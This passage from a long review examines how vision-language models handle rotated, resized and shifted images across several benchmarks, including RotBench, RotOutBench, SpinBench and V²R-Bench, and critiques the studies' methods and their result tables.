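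The advantage of photographs over sketches is open to a similar doubt. Photographs have more nameable content than sketches, but they also have more colour and texture, which rotation leaves unchanged. A model could match two photographs by their brown fur and green grass without recognising a dog. Testing this would require colourful pictures with no nameable content, such as abstract patterns, and SERGE has none.

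The division of scripts into familiar and unfamiliar is also rough. Omniglot serves as the unfamiliar set, but it contains Latin, Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew, Korean and both Japanese syllabaries. The paper's introduction cites Grantha, a historical script of southern India, as a less familiar script with low scores, but an appendix table that ranks scripts by their rotation scores labels it "top-tier". Counts of how often each script appears in training data would allow a proper test, but the companies behind these models don't publish them.

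Gemini's written reasoning may help explain its scores. For a printed C turned by 90°, Gemini named the letter first and then confirmed the rotation. For a Gujarati character, it described the strokes and their arrangement, and Qiu and colleagues saw the same with several other scripts. They treat the lower accuracy on such scripts as proof that Gemini lacks robust geometric reasoning. But the written reasoning also suggests that Gemini tries a geometric method when it has no name for a character, and that this works some of the time. There are only a handful of examples, though, and a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer.

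Finetuning tests the role of names more directly, because it changes what a model has learned about them. After Qiu and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plain descriptions of sketches, with no rotated examples, it detected far more rotated sketches than before.

### Could a model pass without comparing shapes?

High scores on SERGE require as much care to interpret as low ones. The second image in a negative pair shows a different character, so a model could usually answer correctly by comparing the amount of ink or by counting loops or separate dots.

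Psychologists avoid this by using mirror images as the wrong answers, as Shepard and Metzler did with their cube figures. *Visual expertise for aerial- and ground-views of houses* includes an experiment with mirror-reversed letters, which have the same features as normal ones. The human participants made more errors and took longer as the difference in orientation grew. *Mirror-normal difference in the late phase of mental rotation* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2017) also treats telling normal letters from mirrored ones as a task thought to require mental rotation.

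The choice of wrong answers can decide whether a simple program passes a rotation test. *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models* (2025) describes a model that recognises whether one view could be a rotation of another without simulating the rotation. With common objects, the model was almost always right at most angles. With Shepard and Metzler's figures, and mirror images as the wrong answers, it failed at any angle above 10°. *Large Vision Models can solve mental rotation problems* (2025) applies the stricter design to vision encoders by comparing the vectors they produce for rotated and mirrored pairs.

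GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on photographs is weak evidence that it reasons about geometry, because SERGE has no mirrored pairs. Two photographs of different things rarely have the same colours, let alone the same outline, so a model can often tell them apart without reasoning about rotation or scale. A few of the character pairs may also have the wrong label. In Braille, C is two dots side by side and B is two dots one above the other, so a quarter turn makes one into the other. If the answer key treats them as different, a model that correctly answered "Yes" would be marked wrong.

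The human scores have the same limitation. All nine people made no errors, which shows that the task is clear and easy, but they could have looked for a loop or a dot instead of mentally rotating the characters. Response times at each angle would help to show which they did, since Shepard and Metzler's participants slowed steadily as the angle grew, but Qiu and colleagues report times only by script. They also tested people only on rotation, so it is unknown how many of the smallest Omniglot characters a person could read.

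Low scores are harder to excuse because a model that detected loops, dots or the amount of ink, and did not avoid answering "Yes", would have passed. In the few-shot test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a true positive rate of zero on five of the six scripts even after the two worked examples, while GPT-5.2 improved on all six.

There seem to be no published SERGE results for newer models. On a different benchmark, *Spatial-IQ* (2026), scores for mental rotation by 90° range from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model. The tasks differ too much to compare these scores with SERGE's, but some models evidently still had trouble with rotation in July 2026.

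## Can models tell which way up an image is, or predict what a rotation would show?

SERGE gives a model two images to compare. In other tests, the model sees only one image and must work out how far a photograph has been turned from upright, or what a picture would show upside down. Recognising the content is not enough for either task. Memory should help with the first, because models are trained on a great many upright photographs, but much less with the second.

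### Which way up is the photograph?

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, August 2025) tested whether models can tell which way up an image is, using pictures of people, everyday scenes and landscapes from the web. The researchers cropped each picture to a square, so that its proportions would not reveal the rotation, and rotated it counter-clockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. At 90° the top of the scene points left, and at 270° it points right. They showed the model one picture at a time and asked it to choose among the four angles, shuffling the order of the options between questions.

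Some pictures, such as a tabletop photographed from above, look much the same in any orientation. One annotator discarded these and flagged the doubtful cases. Three judges then viewed every flagged picture in all four orientations, and the researchers dropped any picture that at least two judges got wrong. This produced a main set of 300 pictures and a harder set of 50 flagged ones, with 25 pictures in both.

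On the harder set, the three people were right 99% of the time at 0°, 90° and 180°, and 97% at 270°. The filter can't have inflated these scores much, because it removed only two of the 52 pictures they judged. But all three were computer science students with experience of AI research, and one was an author who had also done the first round of filtering.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Average of 90° and 270° |
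|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 | 50 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 | 46.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 63 | 85 | 19 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96 | 38 | 48 | 30 | 34 |
| Molmo-7B-O | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Accuracy on the 50 harder pictures with the basic prompt, in per cent. The models date from 2024 and 2025.*

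High scores on upright pictures are weak evidence that a model can recognise orientation, because a model that always answered "0°" would get them all right. Molmo-7B-O, a small open model, fits that pattern, scoring 100% on upright pictures and 0% on all others. Niu and colleagues suggest that models default to 0° because most training photographs are upright. Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to have the same default, since it got 95% of the upright pictures right but only 3% of the upside-down ones. The larger OpenAI and Google models recognise most upside-down pictures.

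No model in the table scored above 50% on sideways pictures. A model that could tell a picture was on its side, but had to guess which way, would be right half the time.

### Left, right and the number 90

Niu and colleagues next showed models the sideways versions of the 300 pictures and had them choose between only two answers: rotated 90° counter-clockwise, or rotated 270° counter-clockwise, which is the same as 90° clockwise. They tested GPT-5 on only the 50 harder pictures.

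| Model | True direction | Answered counter-clockwise | Answered clockwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Counter-clockwise | 248 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | Clockwise | 259 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Counter-clockwise | 270 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Clockwise | 277 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | Counter-clockwise | 41 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | Clockwise | 13 | 37 |

GPT-4o correctly answered "clockwise" for 41 of the 300 clockwise pictures and wrongly gave that answer for 52 of the counter-clockwise ones. (The paper's text mistakenly gives 52 as the number of correct clockwise answers.) GPT-4o's sensitivity d′, the measure applied earlier to SERGE, is about −0.15, which is effectively zero. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did no better. GPT-5 was right 78 times out of 100, which gives a d′ of about 1.56.

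GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B apparently tend to answer "90" whichever way the picture lies. This is a simpler explanation than the one the paper suggests, which is that the two models may have a perceptual bias towards counter-clockwise rotation. In an appendix, Niu and colleagues repeated the four-way test with the angles measured clockwise, so that "90°" now meant a picture whose top pointed right. If GPT-4o favoured one direction, its scores at 90° and 270° should have swapped. Instead it scored 66% at 90° and 20% at 270°, almost exactly as before. It now correctly identified most of the pictures whose top pointed right, though it had got most of them wrong when the correct answer was "270°". Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the same pattern. The two-way question also offered "90" and "270" as its options, so the same tendency could explain those results.

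A model can perceive a picture correctly and still name the wrong angle, as a written answer from GPT-4o illustrates. The picture, of buildings, had been turned 90° clockwise, which put the sky on the right. GPT-4o correctly placed the sky on the right but said a 90° counter-clockwise turn would put it there, when such a turn puts it on the left. Niu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o also treated a 90° counter-clockwise turn and a 270° clockwise turn as different rotations, although they are the same.

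GPT-5 could usually tell the two sideways directions apart when it had to choose between them, but in the four-way test it got only half the sideways pictures right without written reasoning and 55% with it. Niu and colleagues conclude that it must often mistake a sideways picture for an upright or upside-down one.

The four-way test may also overstate what models can do, because it uses only quarter turns. When the researchers rotated the 300 pictures by random angles and asked the models for the angle in degrees, GPT-4o was off by 61° on average and Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 89°. Random guessing would be off by 90° on average.

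### Hints and written reasoning

The models may have lacked a description of the scene that would have let them identify the image's orientation, so Niu and colleagues tried supplying captions, the coordinates of the main objects, lists of spatial relations such as "horse above person", depth maps and object outlines. They produced each hint from the rotated picture so that it would not reveal the upright version. They also asked the models to reason step by step.

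With GPT-4o on the main set, these changes moved answers from one sideways angle to the other. Accuracy ranged from 46% to 71% at 90° and from 19% to 41% at 270°. Several of the hints greatly improved accuracy at 270°, but the average of the two angles changed little. It was 44% with the basic prompt and between 40.5% and 45% with every addition the researchers tried, including all of them together.

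Some of the hints contained the error they were supposed to correct. GPT-4o wrote the lists of spatial relations and was told to describe the picture literally. When a picture is turned on its side, "above" should become "left of" or "right of", but about a third of the relations GPT-4o listed for an upright picture also appeared in its list for the sideways version. The overlap was 16% for upside-down pictures, in line with the models' better scores at 180°.

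Step-by-step reasoning also had mixed effects. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at 90° from 63% to 88% and cut its accuracy at 270° from 19% to 3%. On upside-down pictures, Niu and colleagues' own figures show GPT-5 staying at 81% and Gemini-2.5-Flash falling from 50% to 44%, although they write that step-by-step reasoning improved every model's results on these pictures. Worked examples did not help. On the 270° pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 9% without examples and 6% after seeing 40 pictures with their correct angles.

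Only one prompt clearly helped with sideways pictures. It included a rotation grid like the one Qiu and colleagues used, but made from copies of the test picture itself. The guided version also included instructions to find the copy that looked most familiar and calculate the original rotation from it. With that version, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 71% at 90° and 74% at 270°, well above the 50% expected from guessing between the two angles. o3 improved from 48% to 75% at 270° but fell from 45% to 31% at 90°, so its average rose only to 53%. Weaker models mostly got worse. The prompt printed in the paper labels two of the four copies "270°", when one of them should be 90°. If the models received this mislabelled grid, a correct one might have helped more.

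### What happened when a model trained on rotated pictures

If the models only lacked practice, finetuning should fix the problem. Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA on 1,000 pictures from MS COCO, a standard collection of photographs. They avoided the remaining pictures from RotBench's source because some closely resembled the test pictures.

Accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from 5% to about 80%, while accuracy on upright pictures stayed very high throughout. Accuracy on sideways pictures never settled. Each time it improved at 90°, it fell at 270°, and later the pattern reversed. Niu and colleagues suggest that the training was caught between two local optima, which are solutions that small adjustments can't improve, or that the vision encoder can't represent the difference between the two angles well.

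The penalty used in supervised finetuning could explain the swings. A model that can't tell the two angles apart minimises its average penalty by giving each a probability of about 0.5, which makes the penalty −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. A tiny update can then raise the probability of one angle from 0.49 to 0.51. This hardly changes the average penalty, but because the model outputs the more likely answer, its answer changes for nearly every sideways picture. If this explanation is right, the model had learned to recognise that a picture was on its side, but not which way it was turned.

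The experiment used only one model and one training set, so it doesn't show that VLMs can't learn to make the distinction. Niu and colleagues note that by 2015 researchers had trained convolutional networks, an older kind of image model, to estimate orientation.

### A vote that recovers the missing direction

The researchers also found a way to get the correct angle from a model that can't tell left from right. A program turns the picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and asks the model for the angle of each version separately. It subtracts the extra turn from each answer, adding 360° if the result is negative, and takes the most common value as the final answer.

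Suppose an idealised model is always right about upright and upside-down pictures but answers "90°" to every sideways one. The next table shows each step of the procedure for two pictures whose true rotations are 90° and 270°.

| True angle | Extra turn | Angle of the new version | Model's answer | Answer minus extra turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0° | 90° | 90° | 90° |
| 90° | 90° | 180° | 180° | 90° |
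| 90° | 180° | 270° | 90° | 270° |
| 90° | 270° | 0° | 0° | 90° |
| 270° | 0° | 270° | 90° | 90° |
| 270° | 90° | 0° | 0° | 270° |
| 270° | 180° | 90° | 90° | 270° |
| 270° | 270° | 180° | 180° | 270° |

The first picture gets three votes for 90° and one for 270°, and the second gets three for 270° and one for 90°. The procedure is right both times, although the model gave the same answer for both original pictures.

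The program supplies the direction, since it keeps track of how far it turned each copy. An extra quarter turn counter-clockwise makes the first picture upside down and the second upright, and the model can tell those apart. The model only recognises a familiar orientation, while the code does the rotation and the subtraction. A high score from voting is therefore evidence about the model and the program together, and doesn't show that the model can reason about direction on its own.

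GPT-4o came close to the ideal case, with 86%, 88%, 80% and 86% at the four angles. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 52% and 56% at each. A model that answered "0°" to every upright or upside-down picture and "90°" to every sideways one would score about the same under this procedure. The correct angle and its opposite would get two votes each, and breaking the tie at random would give 50%.

Voting requires four runs per picture and a list of the possible angles, so it is impractical for arbitrary rotations. A model that could predict how the rotated copies would look wouldn't need the program to make them.

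### Predicting a rotation the model never sees

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether models can predict what a rotation would show. In its benchmark, RotOutBench, a model gets one image and has to say what the image would show after a half turn.

Its more controlled part consists of 342 printed strings of one to five characters. The characters in its published examples are b, d, p, q, 6 and 9, each of which turns into another of the six when upside down. If ρ(c) stands for the upside-down form of a character c, a half turn changes the string

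c₁c₂…cₙ into ρ(cₙ)…ρ(c₂)ρ(c₁).

Rotating the string "bp6" by 180 degrees reverses the order and changes each character, giving "9dq". Wang, Liu and colleagues asked nine small open models to read the original image, read the rotated image, and predict the rotated string from the original image alone.

| Model | Reads original | Reads rotated image | Predicts rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.42 | 99.42 | 0.29 |
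| Kimi-VL-A3B | 98.83 | 99.12 | 2.05 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 97.95 | 97.66 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.20 | 96.20 | 2.34 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.32 | 96.49 | 6.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.27 | 94.74 | 2.05 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.18 | 89.77 | 2.05 |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.68 | 23.98 | 0.29 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.16 | 12.57 | 1.17 |

*Exact matches, in per cent.*

Even these low scores may overstate how well the models predict rotations. Six of the two-character strings, such as "dp", read the same upside down, so a model that copied every string unchanged would score at least 1.75%. Only MiniCPM-V-4.5 did clearly better, with 21 of 342 strings correct.

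Every character turns into another ordinary one when rotated, so the rotated image of "bp6" is a picture of "9dq". High scores on the rotated images therefore don't show that the models can read upside-down text. They do rule out illegible characters as the reason for failure, because the models could read the answer if they saw it.

The prompt wasn't the problem either. Wang, Liu and colleagues tried four others, including one that told the models not to copy the visible string and one that explained the rule, but no model scored above 5.85% with any of them. The published examples of errors include many copies and many half-finished answers. Most of the models answered "q" when shown "q". When shown "6b", several answered "b6", reversing the order without rotating the characters; the correct answer was "q9". Answers were scored by exact match, so partly correct ones like this received no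 credit.

To test whether the difficulty lay in the image, the researchers ran a text-only control in which they typed the strings into the prompt and asked six of the models how each would read after a half turn. Four of the six read every typed string correctly, but none of the six correctly predicted more than 3.22% of the rotated ones. These models don't reliably apply the rule even when they have the exact characters, so the failure isn't purely visual. The failures on images and text may still have different causes, however. A model working from an image could in principle use the shape of a b to find its upside-down form, while one working from text has to know already that an upside-down b looks like a q.

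All the prompts required models to give only the string, without writing out any steps first. A model allowed to write out steps could name the characters, reverse them and replace them one by one. It would then be reasoning about the image through a general procedure, though without picturing anything. Wang, Liu and colleagues didn't test this or any of the leading commercial models.

The benchmark's other part has 68 pictures from the web whose meaning changes upside down, such as directional icons and drawings with two interpretations. The models correctly described between 41% and 59% of the rotated pictures when shown them, but correctly predicted what the rotation would show for only 9% to 26% when working from the originals. When asked to pick the rotated version from four candidates, they scored between 18% and 26%. With only 68 questions, all of these four-choice scores are consistent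 with guessing, which would give 25%.

### Does the model work out the answer and then discard it?

To find out where prediction fails, Wang, Liu and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-VL-9B's internal vector at the point where the model begins its answer. They measured the cosine distance between this vector and the vectors from three other conditions. Cosine distance is 1 − cos(a, b) for vectors a and b, so vectors pointing the same way have a distance of 0.

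The vector from the prediction task was closest to the vector produced when the model received the rotated image with a prompt that also mentioned rotation. It was further from the vector for predicting the same rotation from typed text. The researchers infer that the model partly approaches the state it would be in when reading the rotated image.

They then applied the model's output stage to the vector at each layer and compared the scores of the correct rotated string and the original string. In the late layers, the original string scored higher on average, which fits the copying in the model's answers. The model also gave less attention to the visual tokens, and more to the instructions, than when simply reading.

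The model may therefore have some information about the rotated string but fail to use it. But the closest condition also resembles the prediction task in ways unrelated to the rotated content. Both include an image and a prompt that mentions a 180° rotation, whereas the typed-text condition has no image. Those similarities could bring the vectors together even if the model had worked out nothing about the answer. A useful further control would pair the original image with a prompt that mentions rotation but asks only for the visible string. If the prediction vector were just as close to the vector from that control, the closeness would no longer be evidence for a partly rotated state.

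### Objects that turn in depth

Rotating an image in its plane only rearranges what is already in it. When an object turns on a table, some surfaces disappear and others come into view, so a model has to know or infer the object's shape to predict the new view. *Mind the Gap* reported in March 2025 that 13 VLMs typically performed near chance on spatial tests that included mental rotation.

Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026), in *SPINBENCH*, give a more detailed account. They tested 43 models on 2,739 questions about cars, faces, household objects and computer-generated scenes. People scored 91.2%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 78.5%, followed by Gemini-2.5-Pro with 75.2%. The tasks offer different numbers of options, so Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa,

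κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect score, and negative for a score below chance.

In the mental rotation task, the model sees an object, reads an instruction such as "135 degrees clockwise", and picks the resulting view from four images. GPT-5 had a κ of 0.80 on cars, equivalent to 85% correct, but only 0.45 on household objects and 0.23 on generated scenes. People scored 0.93, 0.67 and 0.92 on the same sets. Familiarity may have helped GPT-5 with the cars, whose fronts and sides are easy to recognise, but we can't tell from this comparison because the sets also differ in shape and difficulty.

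Another task shows two pictures of a person's head, before and after a turn, and asks which way the person turned. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a κ of 0.94 when the question specified the viewer's left and right, and −0.66 when it specified the person's own. With two options, that is 97% and 17% correct. Scoring so far below chance requires information about the direction, so Gemini must usually have detected which way the head turned and answered from the wrong point of view. GPT-5's scores were much closer together, at 0.63 and 0.55. People did worse with the viewer's left and right (0.25) than with the pictured person's (0.61), so the wording may have confused them too.

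Gemini did well with faces but poorly with other objects. When asked whether an object had turned clockwise or counter-clockwise as seen from above, it scored 0.02 on cars and 0.06 on household objects, while people scored 1.00 and 0.93. GPT-5 scored 0.50 on cars and 0.12 on household objects.

The questions about changing viewpoint test whether a model can apply a spatial rule separately from whether it can perceive the scene. Some state the arrangement in words, for example that a tin is closer to the viewer than a box. The tin would then be farther away than the box when seen from behind, and on the right when seen from the left side. The other questions require the model to find the arrangement in the image.

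| | Half turn, arrangement stated | Quarter turn, arrangement stated | Half turn, from image | Quarter turn, from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | −0.12 | 0.35 | −0.06 |

*Cohen's κ. A half turn means viewing from behind, and a quarter turn means viewing from the left or right.*

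When the arrangement was described in words, all four models were perfect on half turns but much worse on quarter turns. RotBench found a similar split with photographs, where 180° was easier than 90° or 270°. A half turn only swaps near with far and left with right, whichever way the viewer moves, while a quarter turn converts near and far into left and right in a way that depends on the direction. Even GPT-5 often got this conversion wrong when the prompt stated the arrangement, so better vision alone wouldn't have fixed its errors. Accuracy dropped when the prompt didn't state the arrangement, which shows that perception also caused errors, especially for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o on half turns.

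Zhang and colleagues also timed people on the 51 kinds of question in the benchmark. Models tended to be less accurate on the kinds that took people longer (r = −0.54). This is a correlation across tasks, unlike the steady rise in response time with angle that Shepard and Metzler found, so it doesn't mean that models and people use the same method.

### How far did the object turn?

In October 2026, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, published a test that varies the angle itself. They used 73 household objects that had been photographed every 5° on a turntable, after removing objects such as vases that look alike from several sides. If two photographs are k steps apart in the set of 72, the angle between them is

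θ = 5° × min(k, 72 − k).

The benchmark tested 12 models on 2,109 questions in eight tasks. When asked whether the object had rotated, the models were right 87.8% of the time on average, and the best came close to 100%. But they averaged only 40.5% when asked whether the rotation was small (under 60°), medium or large (over 120°), compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. On whether the rotation was less than, equal to or more than 90°, the models averaged 37.9% and people 93.3%.

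A model needs little understanding of rotation to get a good detection score. An angle of 0° in the formula gives the same photograph twice, so a model can pass by noticing any difference between the two images.

The hardest task was to choose the exact angle from nine options between 0° and 180°. People were right 56.5% of the time, and their mistakes were usually a neighbouring option, such as 45° instead of 30°. In the three open models the researchers examined closely, 91.8% to 99.6% of answers were 0°, 90° or 180°, a pattern they call *canonical-angle collapse*. The models answered "90°" in 67% to 75% of cases. Those answers were right only 12.9% of the time, compared with the 11.1% of questions for which 90° was correct.

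A model that recognised every 0° pair and answered "90°" to everything else would be right on two of the nine angles, or 22.2% of the time. Two of the three models scored exactly that, and the third, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 24.7%. When the researchers removed the images, at least 97.5% of the answers still fell on the same three angles. The preference for these angles must therefore come largely from the text side of the models, as the preference for "90" on RotBench seemed to.

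Habit is only part of the explanation, because linear probes on these models identified the approximate size of the rotation more accurately than the models did in their answers. When the prompt stated whether the object had rotated and whether the turn was small, medium or large, the three models' averages over the eight tasks rose from 42.3–46.8% to 59.6–65.3%, still below the human average of 81.8%. Some of that gain came from two tasks whose answers were in the added text.

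Finetuning Qwen3-VL-8B on rotation questions raised its average by only 4.4 points, to 51.2%. The clearest gain was on the question that most resembled the training, which asked the model to choose between small, medium and large.

### How current are these scores?

Wang, Cai and colleagues compared GPT-4o, released in May 2024, with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026 and the most recent OpenAI model in any of these tests. The average score over their eight tasks rose from 48.4% to 54.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 53.1% on the small, medium or large question, up from 42.0%, and 34.6% on the nine-way choice of angle, up from 27.2%. It scored 40.3% on whether the rotation was less than, equal to or more than 90°, which was higher than GPT-4o's 37.9% but lower than the 42.0% scored by the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

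The leading models that RotBench and SpinBench tested, such as GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, were released in 2024 and 2025. RotOutBench tested only small open models. None of these studies tested GPT-6, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

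## Do answers to ordinary questions change when the image is rotated, resized or shifted?

Most people who use a VLM ask about the contents of a picture, such as what an object is, how many there are, or whether the cup is on the table. Unlike the questions in RotBench, many of these have the same answer at any rotation, so a model could answer them correctly without knowing which way up the picture is. Rotating, shrinking or slightly shifting an image still changes some of models' answers. The causes include lost detail, the way models divide images into patches, and flaws in the tests.

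### Shifts of a few pixels

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 altered versions of each test image and checked whether the model's answer changed. They shifted the image sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, moving the strip pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. They also cropped it or added a border, shrank it to 90% of its size, rotated it 30° in either direction, and wrote distracting text across it. Their main test was NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so a model can't do well by ignoring the image.

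| Model | Shift | Border or crop | Shrink to 0.9 | Tilt by 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| InternVL | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

*Share of altered images for which the answer changed, in per cent. The last two models saw only the first 560 images.*

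Rosenfeld and colleagues also report that at least one of the 27 versions changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 36% of the images. That figure includes the versions with distracting text, and it rises with the number of versions tried. On another benchmark, SeedBench, at least one of eight shifts affected the answer for 21% of the images, and at least one of two tilts did for 14%, but the rates for a single shift or tilt were 8% and 7%.

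Answers changed much more often for some kinds of question than for others. On SeedBench, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer to 31% of the counting questions but only 14% of the questions about the overall scene.

Many of the unstable answers were low-confidence answers to begin with. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 88% of the time on NaturalBench images where no visual change affected its answer, compared with 79% overall. These images made up 71% of the set, which implies an accuracy of about 56% on the rest, little better than guessing between two options. But small shifts can also affect answers that aren't nearly tied. Shifting one picture by two pixels changed the model's answer about whether it showed two monarch butterflies, and other small shifts sharply raised or lowered the model's probability of "yes".

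### How size and position reach the model

A two-pixel shift is almost invisible to a person, but it changes nearly everything the vision encoder receives. Qwen2-VL, whose patches and tokens the first section described, is a convenient example because its makers published its design. An image passes through three steps:

1. The software resizes the image so that each side is a multiple of 28 pixels. It makes larger changes only if the image has too many or too few pixels in total.
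2. The encoder and the connecting network turn the result into visual tokens, each made from four patches of 14 × 14 pixels.
3. The encoder and the language decoder both use the row and column of each patch or token to keep track of where it lies.

In the encoder, the last step works by rotating vectors. When the encoder compares patches in columns m and n, it computes a vector q from the first and a vector k from the second. It then turns each by an angle proportional to its column number. If R_m stands for the turn for column m, the comparison gives

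(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k).

The result depends on the distance between the columns, n − m, not on the pair's position in the image. Rows work the same way. Moving an object by 28 pixels therefore shifts it by one token and leaves the contents of its patches intact, whereas moving it by two pixels replaces a seventh of the pixels in every patch. If these changes within patches explain the unstable answers, a 28-pixel shift should change fewer answers than a two-pixel shift. Rosenfeld and colleagues only tested shifts of up to 16 pixels, so their results don't show whether it does.

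Resizing has a different effect. Suppose a photograph of 896 × 896 pixels contains a road sign of 560 × 560 pixels. The next table shows how many tokens cover the sign at different sizes.

| Picture | Size of the sign in pixels | Tokens covering the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 560 × 560 | 20 × 20 = 400 |
| Sign at one tenth, photograph the same size | 56 × 56 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Small sign cut out and enlarged tenfold | 560 × 560 | 20 × 20 = 400 |

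*The counts assume that the sign lines up with the grid of tokens. If it doesn't, the small sign touches up to nine.*

Whether shrinking a sign removes information depends on what is on it. If the sign is shrunk to a tenth of its width and height, an arrow shaft 80 pixels wide becomes 8 pixels wide, and a person could still easily tell where the arrow points. For the arrow, only the format has changed, from 400 tokens to four. But in small print, strokes 5 pixels wide shrink to half a pixel and blur into grey. Enlarging the sign again brings back the 400 tokens, but the print stays unreadable.

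Four tokens are enough to hold the small arrow. Each token covers 28 × 28 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 2,352 numbers, and a token in the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2-VL consists of 3,584 numbers. So if the model gets the small arrow wrong, either the encoder has not learned to keep the direction or the decoder has not learned to use it. Failing to read the small print is not evidence about the model's reasoning, because the print is no longer in the image.

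Some models resize every image to one size. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses 336 × 336 pixels, so halving a photograph from 1,344 pixels to 672 makes almost no difference to what its encoder receives.

Many benchmark questions need little detail. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models from four families on MMBench, a general set of multiple-choice questions on which they scored 85% to 91%. Shrinking the images to 15% of their size lowered accuracy by 4.9 points for the Qwen3-VL family and 9.7 for InternVL3.5, and the other two families fell in between. Enlarging the images sixfold lowered it by 26 to 34 points, although enlargement alone removes no detail. The software may have cropped the enlarged images back to their original size, which would have removed most of each scene, but the published settings list only the enlargement factor.

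### Objects and arrows in different places, sizes and orientations

The broadest study of these effects is *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark called V²R-Bench and tested 21 models on it. The benchmark has about 428,000 images, some adapted from existing benchmarks and some made for two basic tasks. In one task the model names an object of one of 90 kinds, and in the other it says which of eight directions an arrow points in. The researchers varied the position, size, orientation and background of the object or arrow.

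| Model | Object: position | Object: size | Object: orientation | Arrow: position | Arrow: size | Arrow: orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 31.9 | 29.8 | 78.2 | 69.5 | 77.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 26.0 | 27.8 | 26.2 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 5.9 | 17.5 | 6.7 | 40.2 | 50.9 | 42.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.6 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 39.9 | 50.8 | 42.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 1.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 19.0 | 21.6 | 19.4 |

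*Accuracy in per cent, averaged over all the positions, sizes or orientations. Guessing would give 1.1% for objects and 12.5% for arrows.*

These scores are very low, but they don't show how much the variations lowered accuracy, because the table has no scores for unvaried images. The object scores may also be too low, because the prompt, "Identify the object in the image", did not list the 90 kinds, and a strict scorer could have marked "trout" wrong where the key had "fish". The background results look unreliable because both accuracies are identical to those for orientation for 13 of the 21 models, which suggests a copying error.

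Fan and colleagues also calculate a robustness score for each model. One component is

C = 1 − √[ (1/N) Σ (M_v − M̄)² ],

where M_v is the accuracy under variation v, M̄ is the average, and N is the number of variations. The square root is the standard deviation, so a model that is right 2% of the time under every variation gets a perfect 1. LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) has an overall robustness of 96.8 out of 100 for objects in different positions, although it named only 1.7% of them. GPT-4o, with 31.5%, has 98.3.

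Size and position had the clearest effects. For the LLaVA model that the researchers examined most closely, accuracy fell as the object shrank and levelled off at its minimum when the object was a tenth of the image's width. They compare this to the limits of human eyesight. If the model was LLaVA-1.5, low resolution may be a simpler explanation, because in a 336-pixel image such an object is only 34 pixels across, or between two and three patches. Unexpectedly, all the models they compared did at least slightly better near the edges of the image than in the middle. InternVL, for example, got 30.3% of the arrows right near the edges and 21.6% in the middle.

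### Where do the errors arise?

Fan and colleagues mainly blame the network connecting the vision encoder to the language decoder. They trained linear probes to predict the arrow's direction from the vectors before and after this network. For LLaVA-1.5, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.6% before the network to 11.7% after it, and they conclude that information was irrecoverably lost. But LLaVA-1.5 itself named the direction correctly 39.9% of the time when the arrow's position varied. (Another table in the paper lists its accuracy as 15% to 18%, still above the probe's.) Some information must have survived in a form that the probe couldn't extract.

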